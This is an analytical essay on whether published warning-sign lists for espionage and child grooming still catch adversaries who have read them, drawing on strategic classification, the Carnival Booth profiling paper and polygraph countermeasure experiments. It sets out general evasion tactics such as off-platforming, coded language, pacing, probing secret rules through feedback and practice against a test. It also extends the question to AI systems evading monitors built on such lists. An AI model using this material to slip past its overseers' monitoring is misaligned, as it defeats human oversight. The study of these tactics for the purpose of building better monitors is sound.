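# Do published warning signs still work? How spies, groomers and AI systems might evade known indicator lists

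## What warning-indicator lists are and how monitors use them

A warning-indicator list is a written set of observable signs that someone may be preparing or committing a harm that is hard to see directly. Each sign, or indicator, is more common in harmful cases than in ordinary ones, but most appear in both. Security services write these lists to detect espionage and the recruitment of spies. Psychologists and child-protection bodies write them to detect grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for sexual abuse and keeps the child from telling anyone. Many of the lists are public because millions of employees, parents and teachers need to notice the signs, which means spies and groomers can read them too.

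### A list for catching spies

One example is Directive 5240.06, the US Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011). Its three tables list what military and civilian staff must report: 24 signs of foreign intelligence activity, ten of international terrorism and 19 that concern computer networks. The 24 include contact with someone who has known or suspected ties to a foreign intelligence service, unexplained visits to foreign diplomatic premises, volunteering for duties that widen one's access to secrets, and spending that a person's income cannot support. The entry on money also covers attempts to explain the wealth by an inheritance, gambling luck or a business success. This makes an obvious cover story an indicator, but it can also flag people whose explanation is true.

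Staff who fail to report any of the first 22 signs risk discipline. They must also report the last two, odd foreign trips and unexplained wealth, but failing to do so cannot alone justify punishment under military law. The department doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that both signs are common among innocent people.

The directive is marked for "unlimited" release, and the department trains its staff on it every year. It also prints the signs as a handout, the Department of Defense's *DoD Reportable Indicators*. The list is still in use. STIG Viewer's *Counter-Intelligence Program* (2025), an entry in a December 2025 security checklist, cites the directive as its authority. The Federation of American Scientists remarked in *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities* that the department had in effect turned millions of its own people into counterintelligence informants.

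Most entries in the directive describe what a colleague might notice about an insider who is becoming a threat. Trainers have since adapted the material to show what a target would see. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a training aid based on the directive, sorts the signs by method of approach, such as unsolicited requests for information, academic contacts, trade shows and foreign visits. Its examples include a stranger who admits that he could not get the information elsewhere because it was classified, or who tells the recipient not to worry about security, and a host who offers an all-expenses-paid lecture trip abroad. Murray's *Coast Guard warns members* (2024) gives Coast Guard members and their families a shorter list of warning signs in social media job offers: pay that is too good to be true, heavy flattery, a company with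 few verifiable details, and a profile that lists the target's old college.

Trainers at the Center for Development of Security Excellence also warn that once a recruiter has picked a target and begun to build a relationship, the meetings become more private, and outsiders have less to observe or report. The best chance to notice the recruitment is early, when the conduct still looks most like ordinary business.

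### Signs of grooming

Lists of grooming signs are usually arranged in stages. For online cases, later researchers most often cite the model in O'Connell's *A typology of cybersexploitation and online grooming practices* (2003). *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka, 2012) summarises the model in six stages: the adult makes the child's acquaintance, builds a relationship by talking about family and school, checks the risk of discovery, insists on a special and exclusive bond, introduces sexual talk, and finally proposes a meeting. It reports that O'Connell allowed the stages to come in any order, whereas *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2021) describes the model as five stages in sequence before the abuse. The order matters when building a monitor because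 software that waits for stage two before looking for stage three will miss a groomer who takes the stages out of order.

*Stages of Sexual Grooming* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016) describes four stages of grooming by an offender from outside the family who meets the child in person. The offender selects a vulnerable child, gains access (by volunteering with children, for instance), builds trust through attention and gifts, and gradually accustoms the child to touch. Winters and Jeglic stressed that no one had yet validated a model of grooming and that their stages were clusters of behaviour that only some offenders show. Eighteen experts reviewed a later version, which adds a fifth stage for conduct after the abuse and names 42 specific behaviours. Winters presented this version to legislators in Vermont in *Sexual Grooming Behaviors* (2023).

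These signs are meant for several kinds of users. The National Children's Alliance's *The Real Red Flags of Grooming* presents them to parents, teachers and coaches. Gupta and colleagues wanted to use them in software that would flag a chat while it was still going on. *The different stages of sexual communication with children*, from the charity Stop It Now, sets out a version of O'Connell's stages for people worried about their own behaviour towards children, so at least one publisher intends possible offenders to read its material.

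Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2022), in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, tested how well the 42 behaviours separate abuse from ordinary kindness. They asked 411 adults who had been sexually abused as children and 502 who had not about each behaviour. The first group answered about their abuser, and the second about a man they had spent a lot of time with before the age of 18.

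| Behaviour | Abused group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Separated the child from peers and family | 29.4% | 2.1% |
| Did activities alone with the child | 58.6% | 29.3% |
| Paid the child compliments | 51.2% | 39.9% |
| Was charming or likeable | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| Had a good reputation or insider status | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Was involved in youth organisations | 8.6% | 41.5% |

Separating a child from family and friends was about fourteen times as common in the abusive relationships, a figure called a likelihood ratio. Compliments barely distinguish the two groups, and charm does not distinguish them at all. Much of the apparent reassurance from youth work in the last row comes from the study's design, because the researchers told a third of the comparison group to think of a coach, teacher, religious leader or similar figure. The two groups also answered differently worded questions,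 from memory, sometimes decades later. These problems probably don't account for the large gaps, but they may account for the small ones.

People without a list do badly at spotting grooming. Winters and Jeglic gave 393 students one of six short stories about a baseball coach and an eight-year-old player, then asked them to rate how likely the coach was to abuse the boy, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 18 among students whose story contained all four stages of grooming and 8 among those whose story contained none. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test compared all six groups at once, so it was poorly suited to detecting a difference between these two. An earlier experiment by the same pair, with 525 students, found a real but modest gap of roughly 30 against 20, though most students who read a story full of warning signs still thought abuse was unlikely.

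### From list to alert

A monitor is a person or program that checks conduct or conversation against a list of warning indicators and raises an alert when they appear. For example, software might watch for grooming on a chat service that children use.

The software first has to observe the messages, so they must pass through a channel it can read. It then matches them against the list. A message asking whether a parent is in the room might match the entry on checking the risk of discovery. Matching takes judgement even when a machine does it, because people don't announce that they are assessing risk, and many children ask each other the same question. Next the software combines the matches, perhaps by adding them up over a conversation or by giving some more weight than others. If the total passes the trigger, the rule that turns observed indicators into an alert, the conversation goes to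 a human moderator, who reads it and decides what to do.

Colleagues at the Department of Defense go through the same steps, but a single listed sign is enough to require a report. For example, someone notices an unexplained trip to an embassy, recognises it as a sign from the annual training and tells the organisation's counterintelligence staff. If none are available, the report goes to a supervisor, who must pass it on within 72 hours. Specialists do nearly all the weighing after the report is made. Asking for many weak reports works only if those specialists have time to sort them.

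Jeglic (2019) gives parents sensible advice on her website. She says that many grooming behaviours mean little alone, but that parents should grow suspicious when several from different stages of grooming appear together, when an adult repeats one very often, or when a severe one (sexual content or touch) appears.

Any alert threshold will miss some abuse, flag some ordinary relationships, or both. Out of 42 possible behaviours, Jeglic and colleagues found a median of 14 in the abusive relationships and six in the comparison group. A monitor that raised an alert at 14 behaviours could therefore miss up to half of the abuse. One that raised an alert at six would flag at least half of the ordinary relationships, and because these vastly outnumber abusive ones among the cases watched, most of its alerts would be false. In practice, monitors would do worse than these medians suggest, because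 the counts include conduct after the abuse, which comes too late for prevention, and because they come from the person who experienced all of the behaviour, whereas a teacher or neighbour would have seen only a fraction.

Software designers have tended to simplify further. An, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Integrated Solutions*, reviewed grooming research up to December 2025 and concluded that social scientists describe a process that unfolds and adapts, whereas computer scientists have mostly reduced it to sorting chats or people into predators and others. Gupta and colleagues had already criticised one such simplification, that most tools on the market counted sexual words. In the 75 conversations their psychologist labelled by hand, relationship-building took up more of the talk than sex did.

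An informed adversary, someone who knows which indicators are monitored and wants to avoid an alert, can interfere at each step from observation to human review. Moving the conversation to a less watched service (off-platforming) makes the conduct harder to observe. Giving ordinary words a private meaning (coded language) makes it harder to match to an indicator. Spreading the conduct over a longer time (pacing) leaves fewer signs for rules that count them within a fixed period. A plausible innocent explanation can persuade the human reviewer to dismiss an alert.

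### The offenders nobody caught

These lists are based mostly on cases that came to light. The training aid from the Center for Development of Security Excellence uses the examples of Wen Chyu Liu, who was convicted of stealing trade secrets after paying current and former co-workers for material, and the ring of ten Russian spies whose arrests the FBI announced. Murray uses Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who went to prison after a Chinese operative posing as a recruiter approached him on LinkedIn. These examples are useful, but they all involve people who were caught.

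A selection effect distorts indicator lists drawn from reported cases. Suppose half of all recruiters flatter their targets clumsily, half do it well, and targets report only the clumsy ones. Every case file will then contain clumsy flattery, and a trainer who works from the files will list it as typical. Colleagues who learn the list will look for clumsy flattery, catch more of the clumsy recruiters and add those cases to the files. The list will seem increasingly effective, while the skilled recruiters carry on as before.

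The grooming data show the problem particularly clearly. Gupta and colleagues used 502 chat transcripts from Perverted Justice, an American volunteer group whose members posed as children online and passed evidence to the police. The group claimed 505 convictions by February 2010, and the transcripts came from those cases. In one of O'Connell's stages, the groomer checks for danger and may ask outright whether the child is a police officer. A man who grew suspicious and left the chat would not have been convicted, so the transcripts include only men whose checks failed.

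Nobody knows how many child sex offenders are never caught. Winters and Jeglic repeat a speculation that as few as 5% are ever apprehended. If that is even roughly right, arrest records leave out most offenders. Jeglic and colleagues surveyed victims instead, which partly addresses this problem because victims can describe abusers who were never taken to court. Such surveys still miss people who do not regard what happened to them as abuse or will not disclose it.

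Offenders who went uncaught may never have read the list. Some were lucky, some had colleagues or neighbours who saw the signs and did nothing, and others worked where nobody was watching. A list can miss most offenders even if none of them tried to evade it.

### Three degrees of knowledge

"Knowing the signs" can mean three quite different things, and arguments about whether published lists still work often slide from one to another.

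The most basic level of knowledge about monitoring is having read the list. Anyone with an internet connection can read the Pentagon's directive or the grooming stages. Readers learn which signs some monitors look for, but not whether anyone around them is looking or how many signs it would take to raise an alert.

Someone who knows that the people around him use a list of warning signs knows more than someone who has only read the list. A Defense Department employee who turns spy has sat through the same yearly training as his colleagues, and he knows that they risk punishment if they don't report him. A groomer who has read a charity's web page cannot tell whether a particular child's mother has read it too. Even the employee's knowledge has limits. The Department of Defense publishes what staff must report, but it refers counterintelligence officers to other instructions for what to do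 with the reports.

An adversary can also practice with feedback, making repeated attempts and learning each time whether the monitor noticed. A chat filter that instantly blocks messages gives this feedback to anyone who keeps trying. Spies get very little of it from a human reporting chain, because the Coast Guard accepts anonymous tips and colleagues can report them without saying so. A spy may hear nothing for years, or until an arrest ends their attempts.

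Some indicators are harder for an adversary to avoid than others. A recruiter can drop the flattery and lose almost nothing, but he can avoid asking for secret information only by spending a great deal or giving up part of his aim, because that information is what he came for.

The same distinctions apply to AI systems. Lists like these were probably in the training data of any language model trained on a large share of the public internet. Such a model may still be unable to tell when a monitor built on them is watching its work, and it may never have had the chance to practise against one. For spies, groomers and AI systems alike, the question is which degree of knowledge an adversary needs to defeat a monitor, and for which indicators.

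## Theory: when knowing the rule is enough to beat it

### What an indicator loses when offenders drop it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sign appears in 60% of grooming conversations and 3% of ordinary ones. Its likelihood ratio is 20, because it is 20 times as common in grooming conversations. A charity then publishes the sign, and three quarters of the groomers who showed it stop doing so. The sign now appears in 15% of grooming conversations but still in 3% of ordinary ones, because ordinary people have no reason to change, so the ratio falls to 5.

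How often an alert is right also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful. To combine the two, multiply the odds of harm before the alert by the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The sign raises them to 20 to 9,999, which makes about one alert in 500 correct. Once the groomers have adapted, the odds reach only 5 to 9,999, or about one in 2,000. Here are the same figures as counts in a million conversations:

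| | Before groomers adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on the 100 harmful conversations | 60 | 15 |
| Alerts on the 999,900 ordinary conversations | 29,997 | 29,997 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 0.20% | 0.05% |

The moderators' workload hardly changes, so they could easily miss that the sign has lost most of its value. The weakened sign still leads them to 15 harmful conversations, whereas they would expect to find three by reading 30,000 conversations at random. A sign beats random reading as long as its likelihood ratio is above 1, which in this example holds until 95% of the groomers who showed it have dropped it.

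Most monitors combine signs, which increases both the benefit of using them and the loss when people adapt. Suppose a monitor flags a conversation only when it contains three signs like this one, each appearing independently of the others. Before anyone adapts, it flags about 22 of the 100 harmful conversations and 27 ordinary ones, so 44% of alerts are correct. If groomers then drop each sign three quarters of the time, independently, the monitor will usually catch nobody in a million conversations, and about 1% of alerts will be correct. If instead three quarters of groomers have read the list and drop all three signs, while the rest change nothing, the monitor still catches about five, and one alert in six is correct. It catches only groomers who never read the list, which worsens the selection effect in the case files.

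### When hiding a sign is worth the cost

The example took it for granted that three quarters of groomers would drop the sign. Whether they would depends on what dropping it costs them, and computer scientists study that choice under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it out as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) anyone according to their features. The Contestant starts with features *x*, knows the rule, and can change to other features *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*. He chooses

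Δ(x) = the *y* that maximises *f(y) − c(x, y)*.

Acceptance is worth 2 more to a Contestant than rejection, so one facing rejection changes his features only if he can get accepted for less than 2. The Jury's score is the probability that its verdict is correct for the person's original features.

Hardt and colleagues' opening example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' house, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books. In monitoring, the equivalent of admission is being judged harmless. Suppose a spy recruiter loses 0.1 units of payoff by dropping his flattery and 5 by never asking for secret information. He will drop the flattery if the rule flags it, but if the rule flags requests for secrets, he must either make the request and trigger the alert or give up the operation.

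Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers would find it easy to change the number of words but hard to cut web links or phone numbers, because removing these loses customers. Their rule classified the reviews more accurately than a standard one, even when spammers gamed only a little and when the assumptions about difficulty were partly wrong. However, the gaming was simulated, with no real spammers responding to the rule, and the researchers admit that their figures for how hard each feature is to change were "rather arbitrary".

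A Jury that can predict the gaming can offset it by raising the threshold. Suppose the school wants families who own more than 100 books, and a family will buy up to 50 more to get in. The school should ask for 150. Families that started with more than 100 will reach that number, and the rest won't try. The drawback is that an honest family with 110 books now has to buy 40 it doesn't want.

This remedy is a poor fit for a grooming monitor. In the school game everyone knows the rule and adapts to it, whereas most people on a chat service have never seen a list of grooming signs and aren't trying to pass a test. If moderators started flagging weaker signs to catch groomers who had toned down their behaviour, they would also flag more ordinary people, who hadn't changed theirs.

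The solution of a single bar at the right height requires "separable" costs, which means that each set of features is assigned a number and the cost of changing one set into another is just the difference between their numbers. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises this as a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement, since it implies that of any two sets of features, one can always be turned into the other at no cost. Hardt and colleagues proved that without some such restriction, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so in general no efficient method is likely to exist. The Contestant in their model also knows the whole rule, including the trigger, whereas someone who has only read a published list knows much less.

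### Signs that are expensive to fake

*Trust as Type Detection* (Bacharach and Gambetta, 2001) considers the problem from the viewpoint of someone deciding whom to trust. People can't observe honesty directly, so they rely on outward signs of it, which dishonest people have good reason to copy. A sign supports trust when it is manageable for honest people to show but too difficult for mimics.

Warning indicators work the other way around, because the adversary passes as ordinary by not showing the signs. An indicator is hard to evade when ordinary people lose little by avoiding the behavior it flags but the adversary can't do without it. For example, a coach who doesn't need to be alone with a child loses very little by keeping the door open, while an abuser loses his opportunity.

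A sign can be hard to avoid and still give a monitor only weak evidence. In the survey by Jeglic, Winters and Johnson, doing activities alone with the child had a likelihood ratio of only 2, compared with 14 for separating the child from peers and family. A list-writer needs signs that are both hard to avoid and strong evidence, but published lists seldom give figures for either.

Some people can also fake more easily than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who vary in both this ability and their natural behaviour. As the stakes rise, observed behaviour reveals more about people's ability to fake and less about how they would naturally behave. Showing the behaviour to more observers can also make it less informative to existing observers. So each new platform or agency that adopts a shared list of warning signs increases the reward for learning to evade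 that list.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik advise relying on a fakeable measure less than the data seem to justify. Suppose a lender finds that the best weight to put on a measure is 1 when nobody games it. Once she announces that weight, borrowers start gaming the measure and it becomes less informative, so she lowers the weight until it is the best one for the data it produces, say 0.7. Frankel and Kartik showed that she can do better by committing to a weight below 0.7, because borrowers then have less reason to game the measure. That commitment is hard to keep, because once the data are in, she would make better decisions by giving the measure more weight. If borrowers expect her to do that, the benefit disappears.

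A monitor should therefore give flattery some weight, but never enough to decide a case. This advice is less useful for signs that an adversary can hide without effort or loss, because the adversary will drop those however little weight they carry.

### Beating a rule without reading it

The adversaries discussed so far knew the rule, but Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that a group could also beat a secret one. They wrote the paper for a course on law and ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published it in *First Monday*. They were writing about the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration had introduced in the late 1990s. CAPS compared each passenger with a confidential profile of a terrorist and picked out a few on each flight for a closer search.

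The profile was secret, but passengers could tell when CAPS had selected them because guards unpacked their bags or sent them to a separate line. A terrorist group could therefore evade CAPS without knowing what was in the profile. It could send its members on harmless trips, see which of them CAPS didn't select, and use one of those for the attack.

Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two airports that can each search 8% of passengers closely. One chooses all 8% at random. The other chooses 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assumed that a close search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the ordinary checkpoint 25% of the time, and they called these figures arbitrary. If *C* is the chance that the profile selects the attacker, the chance of catching him is

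- 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29% at the random airport;
- 0.75 × (0.02 + *C*) + 0.25 × (0.98 − *C*) = 26% + *C*/2 at the profiling airport.

The profile selects 6% of all passengers, so it does better than random search if *C* is above 6%. At 6%, its likelihood ratio is about 1, the same break-even point as in the grooming example. A group that tests its members often enough pushes *C* towards zero, and the profiling airport then catches 26% of attackers. Chakrabarti and Strauss describe this as four percentage points worse than random search, but their figures give a difference of three.

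They also ran a simulation to see how many trips the group would need. Every passenger got a threat score drawn from a bell curve. Under a moderately good profile, scores averaged 50 for terrorists and 30 for everyone else. Under a highly tuned one, the averages were 70 and 20. A simulated group kept recruiting until it found a member who had made a set number of trips without a CAPS flag, then sent that member to attack. The researchers simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile and number of trips. After four trips without a flag, the profile did worse than random search, and after six it was useless, with little difference between the two profiles.

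Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that any system of this kind "is bound to be less secure" than random selection. Their own numbers don't support so strong a claim. A profile that attackers have fully learned lowers the airport's catch rate by only three percentage points, because the airport gave up only random searches of 6% of passengers to use it. A profile that works can raise the catch rate by far more. If it would select half of the attackers who had not tested it, the airport would catch 51% of them. On those figures, profiling remains better than random selection unless about 88% of attackers test it successfully first. The most dangerous groups may be the ones that would, but that is a claim about terrorists that the simulation can't settle.

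One of the real cases they discuss also doesn't fit the theory well. They cite *Newsweek* reports that the hijackers of September 11, 2001 rehearsed on the same flights beforehand, and note that CAPS failed to flag the luggage of ten of the 19. That implies it flagged the other nine, a selection rate of 47%, which is far above 6% even after rehearsals. This is weak evidence either way, because a flag at the time led only to a scan of checked bags, and the hijackers may not have cared whether they were flagged.

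Failures also have no consequences for the simulated group. With the highly tuned profile, roughly five recruits in six would score too high to be useful, but the group can always find another, and the authorities never become suspicious of an earlier recruit's repeated flights. Chakrabarti and Strauss argue that real groups are diverse and patient enough to find a usable recruit, but accept that a profile may catch many terrorists who act alone.

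*Carnival Booth* concedes two further limits. If passengers can't tell whether CAPS has selected them, the group learns nothing from its trips, and an airport could arrange this for checked luggage by scanning flagged bags more thoroughly out of sight. The group also can't safely test the search itself, because finding out whether a scanner detects explosives means carrying explosives through it and being arrested if it does. The attack therefore needs feedback that is quick, clear and free of risk, which a chat filter is much more likely to give than a colleague who quietly reports a suspicion.

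### What secrecy takes away, and from whom

If feedback can reveal a secret rule, secrecy at best delays its discovery. Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) showed in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that secrecy can also make the decision-maker's own results worse.

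Ghalme and colleagues studied a lender that has already raised its bar to allow for gaming, as in the school example. If the rule is public, creditworthy applicants know how far they have to improve their figures and do so. If it is secret, they guess from the cases of friends and neighbours, and many fall short or change the wrong thing. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public. The price can be negative, in which case secrecy helps. They proved that it is positive whenever the share of applicants whose outcome changes under secrecy is more than twice the error rate of the lender's public rule.

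A simulation then used 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper to model how applicants would respond. Keeping the lender's rule secret raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen only a few other decisions, and by about four when they had seen 4,096. About half of the creditworthy applicants with few examples to go on lost an approval that a public rule would have given them. People with few connections on the site did worst. One simulated applicant would have got the loan on her true figures, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she altered her application and the lender turned her down.

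This is a good argument against secret credit scores, but much of it doesn't apply to spies and groomers. Secrecy hurts the lender because it needs honest applicants to respond to the rule. A grooming monitor can work without honest users changing how they chat, so among users, keeping its rule secret mostly hurts groomers. The larger loss falls on parents, teachers and colleagues, who don't get to learn the signs, and models of a lender and its applicants don't include them.

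*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers an option between publication and secrecy, in which a decision-maker releases the same partial information about the rule to everyone. One way to do this would be to publish the warning signs but hide the trigger.

When rules change, adversaries may still be working from old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, with a number γ between 0 and 1 setting how slowly they forget. Secrecy can then multiply the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9, because the decision-maker no longer knows which version people are reacting to. The limit describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how much worse hidden rules usually do. But it does suggest that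 designers who keep revising a monitor in secret may be unable to tell whether groomers are evading the current version or one from two years ago.

### Checking at random

Random checks are harder to game because people don't know which rule will be applied to them. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proposes that the decision-maker announce a set of rules and the probability of using each. Suppose there are two signs, each takes a recruiter 1.5 units of effort to hide, and passing as harmless is again worth 2 units more to him than an alert. If the monitor always checks the same sign, he hides that one and comes out 0.5 ahead. If it tosses a coin to choose which sign to check, hiding one gets him through half the time, for an average gain of 1, which is less than the 1.5 units of effort. Hiding both gains him 2 but takes 3. He therefore does best to hide nothing,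 and the monitor catches him whichever sign it checks.

Checking both signs every time would deter him just as well. The coin toss halves the work, but it lets through half of the offenders who only ever show one sign. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) treats this as a trade-off between lost efficiency and the better behaviour that randomness can induce. It also considers whether randomness could reduce unfairness when gaming is easier for some groups than for others.

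How much checking is worthwhile depends on the defender's costs. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, compared the problem to calling a bluff in poker. Let *d* be the cost of an investigation, *l* the loss from missing a mimic, and *p* the chance that a mimic gets through an investigation. Investigating pays when the share of mimics among those who look genuine is above

*d* / (*l*(1 − *p*)).

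In the grooming example, one alert in 500 is right before the groomers adapt. If investigations never miss, following up an alert is therefore worthwhile when missing a groomer is at least 500 times as bad as having to investigate. After the groomers adapt, one alert in 2,000 is right, so the threshold rises to 2,000 times. Groomers who drop a sign therefore avoid some alerts and may also lead a moderator with a tight budget to stop following up the rest.

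Fearon's most surprising result applies when defenders investigate some people but not all. If mimics become more common, investigating is more worthwhile, so defenders do more of it and mimicry falls back. The share of mimics settles at the threshold above, which doesn't depend on how badly the mimics want to succeed. Within this range, raising the stakes for both sides reduces attempts, because defenders become less willing to let anyone through. If the stakes rise further and investigations are only moderately accurate, defenders end up investigating everyone, and attempts increase again.

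An investigation can harm an honest person, such as an employee whom colleagues wrongly suspect of spying. Fearon assumes that it always clears such people and does them no harm. Profiles make the harm worse by selecting the same people repeatedly. Chakrabarti and Strauss report that security staff unpacked the bags of Charles Simonyi, a Microsoft executive, on one business trip after another. Random selection would have spread the searches more fairly, but on a chat service it would mean reading 30,000 private conversations to find three groomers.

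## Laboratory experiments: people told what the examiner looks for

Psychologists have tested the assumption, made in models of gaming, that people who know a rule can act on it. They give volunteers something to hide, tell some of them what the examiner looks for, and count how many avoid detection. Some of these experiments use the polygraph, or lie detector, and others use methods for judging whether a person's account of an event is true. The volunteers weren't spies or groomers, but the researchers chose at random who learned the criteria, so the informed and uninformed groups should otherwise have been alike. Offenders who happen to have read a list may differ in other ways from those who haven't.

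### Reading about the polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, sweating and similar reactions while an examiner asks questions. In the comparison question test, the version most common in American criminal cases, some questions are about the crime and others, the comparison questions, are about vaguer misdeeds that nearly everyone has committed, such as taking something that belonged to someone else. The theory is that guilty people react more to the questions about the crime and innocent people react more to the comparison questions. To pass, a guilty person has to react more to the comparison questions.

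*Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test* (Honts and Alloway, 2007) examined whether a book could teach people to beat a polygraph test. Half of the 40 volunteers committed a mock crime. Ten of the guilty and ten of the innocent then had a week with a book that explained the test in detail and discussed possible countermeasures, which are deliberate changes in behaviour intended to spoil the test. All 40 took the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, a version of the comparison question test in which the examiner tells people to lie on the comparison questions. The book made no significant difference to how well the test worked. Volunteers who said they had used countermeasures were less likely to test as truthful.

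Honts and Alloway concluded that worries about freely available information "seem unfounded", but groups of ten are too small to support that conclusion. If one of the ten uninformed guilty people had passed and five of the ten informed ones had, the difference would still not be statistically significant on a standard test, even though the book would have increased the number who passed fivefold.

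An older experiment tested both information and practice, and its result for information was the same. Rovner (1986), in *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception for Subjects With Prior Knowledge*, recruited 84 men through a newspaper advertisement in Salt Lake City, of whom 72 completed the experiment. Half of the 72 stole a ring from a secretary's desk, and all 72 could earn a $10 bonus by appearing truthful. A third of the men waited for 40 minutes before the test. Another third spent that time studying a booklet and tape that explained the theory behind the test, showed photographs of the reactions that examiners score, and suggested countermeasures. The rest received the same material and took two practice tests, then looked at their own charts and discussed with an experimenter how well they had done.

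Neither the examiner nor the person who scored the charts knew who was guilty or who had read what. Positive scores pointed to truthfulness and negative scores to deception, but the scorer called anything between −5 and +5 inconclusive.

| | No information | Information | Information and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty men who passed | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Innocent men who failed | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
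| Inconclusive results | 2 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Average score, guilty | −12.6 | −10.9 | −5.7 |
| Average score, innocent | +18.1 | +15.2 | +5.6 |

Excluding inconclusive results, the test correctly classified 95.5% of the men in each of the first two groups and 71.4% of those who had practised. So reading the booklet alone helped no guilty man pass, but reading it and then practising helped three.

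Only three guilty men passed, all in the practice group, and that is too few to support a firm conclusion. If those three would have passed in any group, chance would have put them all in the practice group about 3% of the time. The count also depends on allowing inconclusive results. When Rovner forced a verdict on everyone from the first three runs of the questions, four guilty men passed in the practice group and one in each of the other two groups. Chance alone would put at least four of those six in the practice group about 8% of the time. The result is suggestive, and would be stronger if someone had repeated it with a few hundred people.

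### What practice did

Rovner's data only partly fit the idea that the men learned a skill by trial and error. Practice also lowered the scores of the innocent men, and by more than it moved the scores of the guilty. Only one innocent man in the practice group reported using any countermeasure, and he wasn't one of the three who were wrongly classified as deceptive.

One explanation is that the practice tests dulled everyone's reactions, because the men had just answered very similar questions twice. The guilty men would then have benefited from practice without learning a technique. The three who passed had mostly used the same methods that failed for the other guilty men, which also suggests that skill doesn't fully explain why they passed.

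Yankee and Grimsley (2000), in *Test and Retest Accuracy of a Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Test*, examined the effect of repeating the test on people who had not been briefed on how it works. They tested 72 students on two consecutive days about the theft of a digital watch. After the first test, the examiner gave a third of them a correct verdict, a third a wrong one and a third none. Three of the 36 guilty students passed the first test and five passed the second. No innocent student failed the first test, and one failed the second. Neither the repetition nor the verdicts made a significant difference.

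Taking the test again and being told only the verdict therefore seem to do little by themselves. Rovner's men knew what the examiner would look for and could check their own charts for it. That combination probably explains their results better than repetition does, though the students also had a night between their tests, which gave their reactions time to recover.

Other experiments on feedback have had mixed results. Yankee and Grimsley cite a review of twelve studies, six of which found that telling people their result affected later tests and six of which did not. The most striking positive result appears in *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity*, a chapter of a 1983 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In that experiment, 13 of 16 people who believed they had beaten a first test escaped detection on the next, compared with one of 16 in a control group.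 However, the experiment used a different kind of polygraph test, which looks for signs that a person recognises a hidden item, and confidence may matter more in that kind of test.

People who have only read about a test are also poor judges of whether they are beating it. Seven of Rovner's informed guilty men, including four who had practised, thought the examiner would believe them, but only one was right. Someone who adjusts his behaviour to a published list of warning signs could easily make the same mistake, and he would have no chart to check against.

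### Expert training and improvised attempts

Training by an expert has produced higher escape rates than reading or brief practice. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) summarises a series of mock-crime experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which a research assistant coached guilty volunteers in person, to imitate a hostile intelligence service preparing an agent. About half of the trained volunteers beat the test. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter reports an escape rate of 78% in one of the early experiments.

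These rates may not be reliable, because results on single techniques have sometimes failed to repeat. The same chapter describes a countermeasure that cut detection from 75% to 10% in one laboratory and had no effect in another. It also describes an experiment in which trained actors were told to appear innocent but not told what the examiner measured. The examiner caught all of them. Their acting skill evidently did not make up for not knowing the criteria, which in Rovner's experiment was not enough without practice.

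Honts and colleagues then looked at what people do without coaching. They recruited 192 people, half of whom stole an envelope containing a dollar, and asked everyone afterwards whether they had tried to influence the test. Nearly 90% of the guilty said they had, but it made no difference to their scores. Results were similar in an earlier experiment, from 1988, in which 65% of the guilty volunteers tried to influence the test and none of those who did passed.

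Surprisingly, 46% of the innocent volunteers had also tried to look more truthful. Their scores averaged −3.9, on the deceptive side, whereas innocent volunteers who hadn't tried averaged +4.6. Honts and colleagues take this to mean that the attempts backfired. They may be right, but the volunteers chose whether to try, and nervous people could have been more likely both to do so and to react badly to the questions.

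Honts and colleagues concluded that countermeasures had been shown to threaten the polygraph only when people received hands-on training from an expert, and that the results supported its continued use. They cite Rovner's finding that information had no effect but leave out his practice group. Perhaps they would count an experimenter's comments on two charts as expert training. If so, little training is needed, since Rovner's men had less than an hour.

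### Can an examiner spot the evasion?

Attempts to beat a test could themselves be warning signs. The Department of Defense's reporting list, for example, counts suspicious explanations for sudden wealth as an indicator. Honts and colleagues report that a police polygraph examiner in Ohio went much further, testifying in 1999 that people use countermeasures only to cover deception.

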